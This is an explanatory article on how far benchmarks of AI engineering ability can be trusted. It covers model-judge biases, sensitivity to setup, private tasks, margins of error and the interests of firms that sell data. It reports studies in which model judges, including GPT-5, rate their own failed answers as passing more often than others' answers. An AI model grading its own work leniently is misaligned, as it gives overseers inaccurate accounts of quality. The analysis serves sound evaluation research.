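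Objective criteria seem to reduce this risk. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model judges with three people on the same answers. On task quality, the models agreed with the people 88% as much as the people agreed with each other, but this fell to 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics. Judging whether a beam sags too much should be closer to grading task quality, while judging whether a report is persuasive should be closer to using the subjective rubrics.

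### Biases of model judges

Early model judges often favored longer answers, but this seems to have largely gone away in direct comparisons. For each of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues studied, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011, though they tested only one rubric.

Some language-model judges still favour an answer because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed them each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge without this bias would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19. The last two gave almost the same verdicts when they judged the pairs again, so repeating a test doesn't reveal the bias. Grading one answer at a time against a rubric avoids position bias.

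However, rubrics don't prevent judges from favouring their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met, using criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passes a particular test. GPT-5 made this mistake 20 times as often with its own code as with code from unrelated models, though the error was rare, as 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. A model that misinterpreted a problem when writing the code may also misinterpret it when judging, so the bias may not be favouritism in the ordinary sense.

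On HealthBench, a test of medical advice with more subjective criteria, model judges' bias toward their own answers changed scores by up to 10 points. The bias isn't universal, since Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to overrate its own answers than other models'. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Hiding who wrote each answer doesn't solve the problem either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models judging medical answers ranked their own higher than outside judges did, and that telling them who had written each answer slightly weakened the effect.

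In *Enginuity*, no model grades its own output, but a judge may also favour other models from the same developer. GPT-6 Sol grades two other OpenAI models on the sudo L7 leaderboard. Such a bias can't explain who leads it, because three Claude models pass 46% to 52% of attempts and the best OpenAI model passes 34%.

### A score belongs to a model and its setup

Even with perfect grading, a score depends on the prompt, tools, harness and reasoning time as well as the model. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, measures these effects by rerunning the benchmarks MMLU, ScienceQA, SceMQA and MatSciBench, which covers materials science. Changing the prompt moved accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, and could raise it on one type of task and lower it on another. Removing tools cut o4-mini's score on MatSciBench from 74% to 38%. The paper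 argues that engineering benchmarks are especially sensitive to the setup because they combine calculations that need tools with questions that contain images.

Tools may not account for all 36 points. In *MatSciBench* (2025), o4-mini scored 71% on questions without images and 44% on questions with them. *MatSciBench* labels results obtained with an added tool, and o4-mini's scores have no such label. If o4-mini answered without a tool, some other difference in setup must have helped to produce the 38%. That would support the paper's main argument but make tools a smaller part of the explanation.

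Some leaderboards put scores from different setups under one name. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability* gives the example of GPT-5.5, which scored 41.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with tools and several parallel lines of reasoning, scored 57.2%, and both scores appeared on leaderboards as GPT-5.5.

The harness matters more in some fields than in others. It has the largest effect on SWE-bench Verified scores, according to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*. But *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* found that the agent framework made surprisingly little difference in chemistry and materials science, where success depended more on whether the tools suited the task. On PLE, too, switching harnesses typically changed a model's score by only about three points.

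*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that adding tools raised accuracy on questions a program could answer, but also made comparisons between reasoning with and without tools depend more on the wording of the prompt.

*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* recommends that benchmark papers publish at least the full setup and the key ablations (results with one component removed), and ideally a range of scores across reasonable setups. Epoch AI suggests using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what is currently possible. An engineering firm may also need to test models in the software it already uses.

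### Public tasks and private tasks

Anyone can check a public benchmark for answer-key faults like those Ran and colleagues found, but public tasks are also the most exposed to contamination.

Private tasks reduce that risk but make outsiders rely on the owner's checks. FrontierMath, for example, is a research-mathematics benchmark with mostly unpublished problems. According to *Why the Leaderboard Lies*, Epoch AI found and fixed errors in 42% of its problems in June 2026, after AI companies had already cited scores on the test. Private tasks can still leak, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires sending it the tasks.

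PLE compromises by making only some of its tasks public. Readers can judge the quality of those tasks, but have to assume that the private ones are similar. In sudo L7, 38 of the 60 tasks use private code from three companies, which makes them realistic and unlikely to be in training data. Its leaderboard is public, and researchers can ask for access to the tasks. A benchmark owner could also let independent engineers audit private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, or publish old tasks when new ones replace them.

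### Small task sets and expensive experts

Engineers' pay for PLE's 85 tasks came to about $335,000, which helps to explain why such benchmarks are small. The formula for an exam score's margin of error also applies to pass-or-fail tasks, and the 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors. At a pass rate of 50%, this gives:

| Number of tasks | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 26, as in OWE-Bench | √(0.25/26) = 9.8 points | ±19 points |
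| 85, as in PLE | √(0.25/85) = 5.4 points | ±11 points |

These margins are a worst case for independent tasks. OWE-Bench and PLE give partial scores, which usually vary less than passes and failures, and comparing two models on the same tasks reduces the effect of luck. Claude Fable 5.2's ten-point lead on OWE-Bench can therefore be convincing with only 26 tasks. But PLE's tasks aren't fully independent, because 44 of them come from just 12 projects. If tasks from the same project always had the same result, PLE would in effect have only 53 tasks and a standard error of 6.9 points.

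Repeating each task reduces the chance variation in a model's answers, but not the variation that comes from the makers' choice of tasks. Models attempt each sudo L7 task three times, for 180 attempts in total. The margin of error for a score of 50% would be ±7.3 points if all the attempts were independent, and ±12.7 if the three attempts at a task always had the same result. Either way, the top three Claude models are too close to rank, while Claude Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Fable 5.1 is too large to be luck.

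The top score on a leaderboard also tends to be too high, because when several models are similar, the one in first place has probably been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. On 12 of them, several models could not be distinguished from the leader. The largest correction was 3.9 points, on a 50-task instruction-following test where 19 of 81 models shared the leading tier.

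Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. For PLE, that would mean 340 tasks and about $1.3 million in engineers' pay at the same rates, not including the cost of running models.

### Firms that sell both tests and training data

Companies that already employ many experts can build these benchmarks most easily. Some also sell training data to AI developers, and they can use a benchmark on which leading models do badly to advertise the kind of data that might improve those models. Surge AI made sudo L7, and its researchers have used expert rubrics as rewards in training models. Han and colleagues describe Mercor, which supplied PLE's engineers, as their data vendor.

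The way these firms choose tasks could serve that interest without anyone falsifying a score. Every sudo L7 task began with a place where a leading model failed, so low scores on sudo L7 partly result from selection, as they do on Humanity's Last Exam. Training data can also resemble a test without copying it, for example if the same experts write both in the same style. A developer that buys the data might then improve its model's benchmark scores more than the model's performance in practice.

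None of this is evidence that Surge AI or Mercor has distorted its results. Both have a reason to be accurate, since AI developers can run many of the tasks themselves and would notice if good solutions kept failing. By contrast, AI developers who publish their own scores want their models to look capable. Test makers could make these conflicts easier to judge by disclosing who paid for a benchmark, which developers buy their data, and whether the same people wrote the benchmark and the data.
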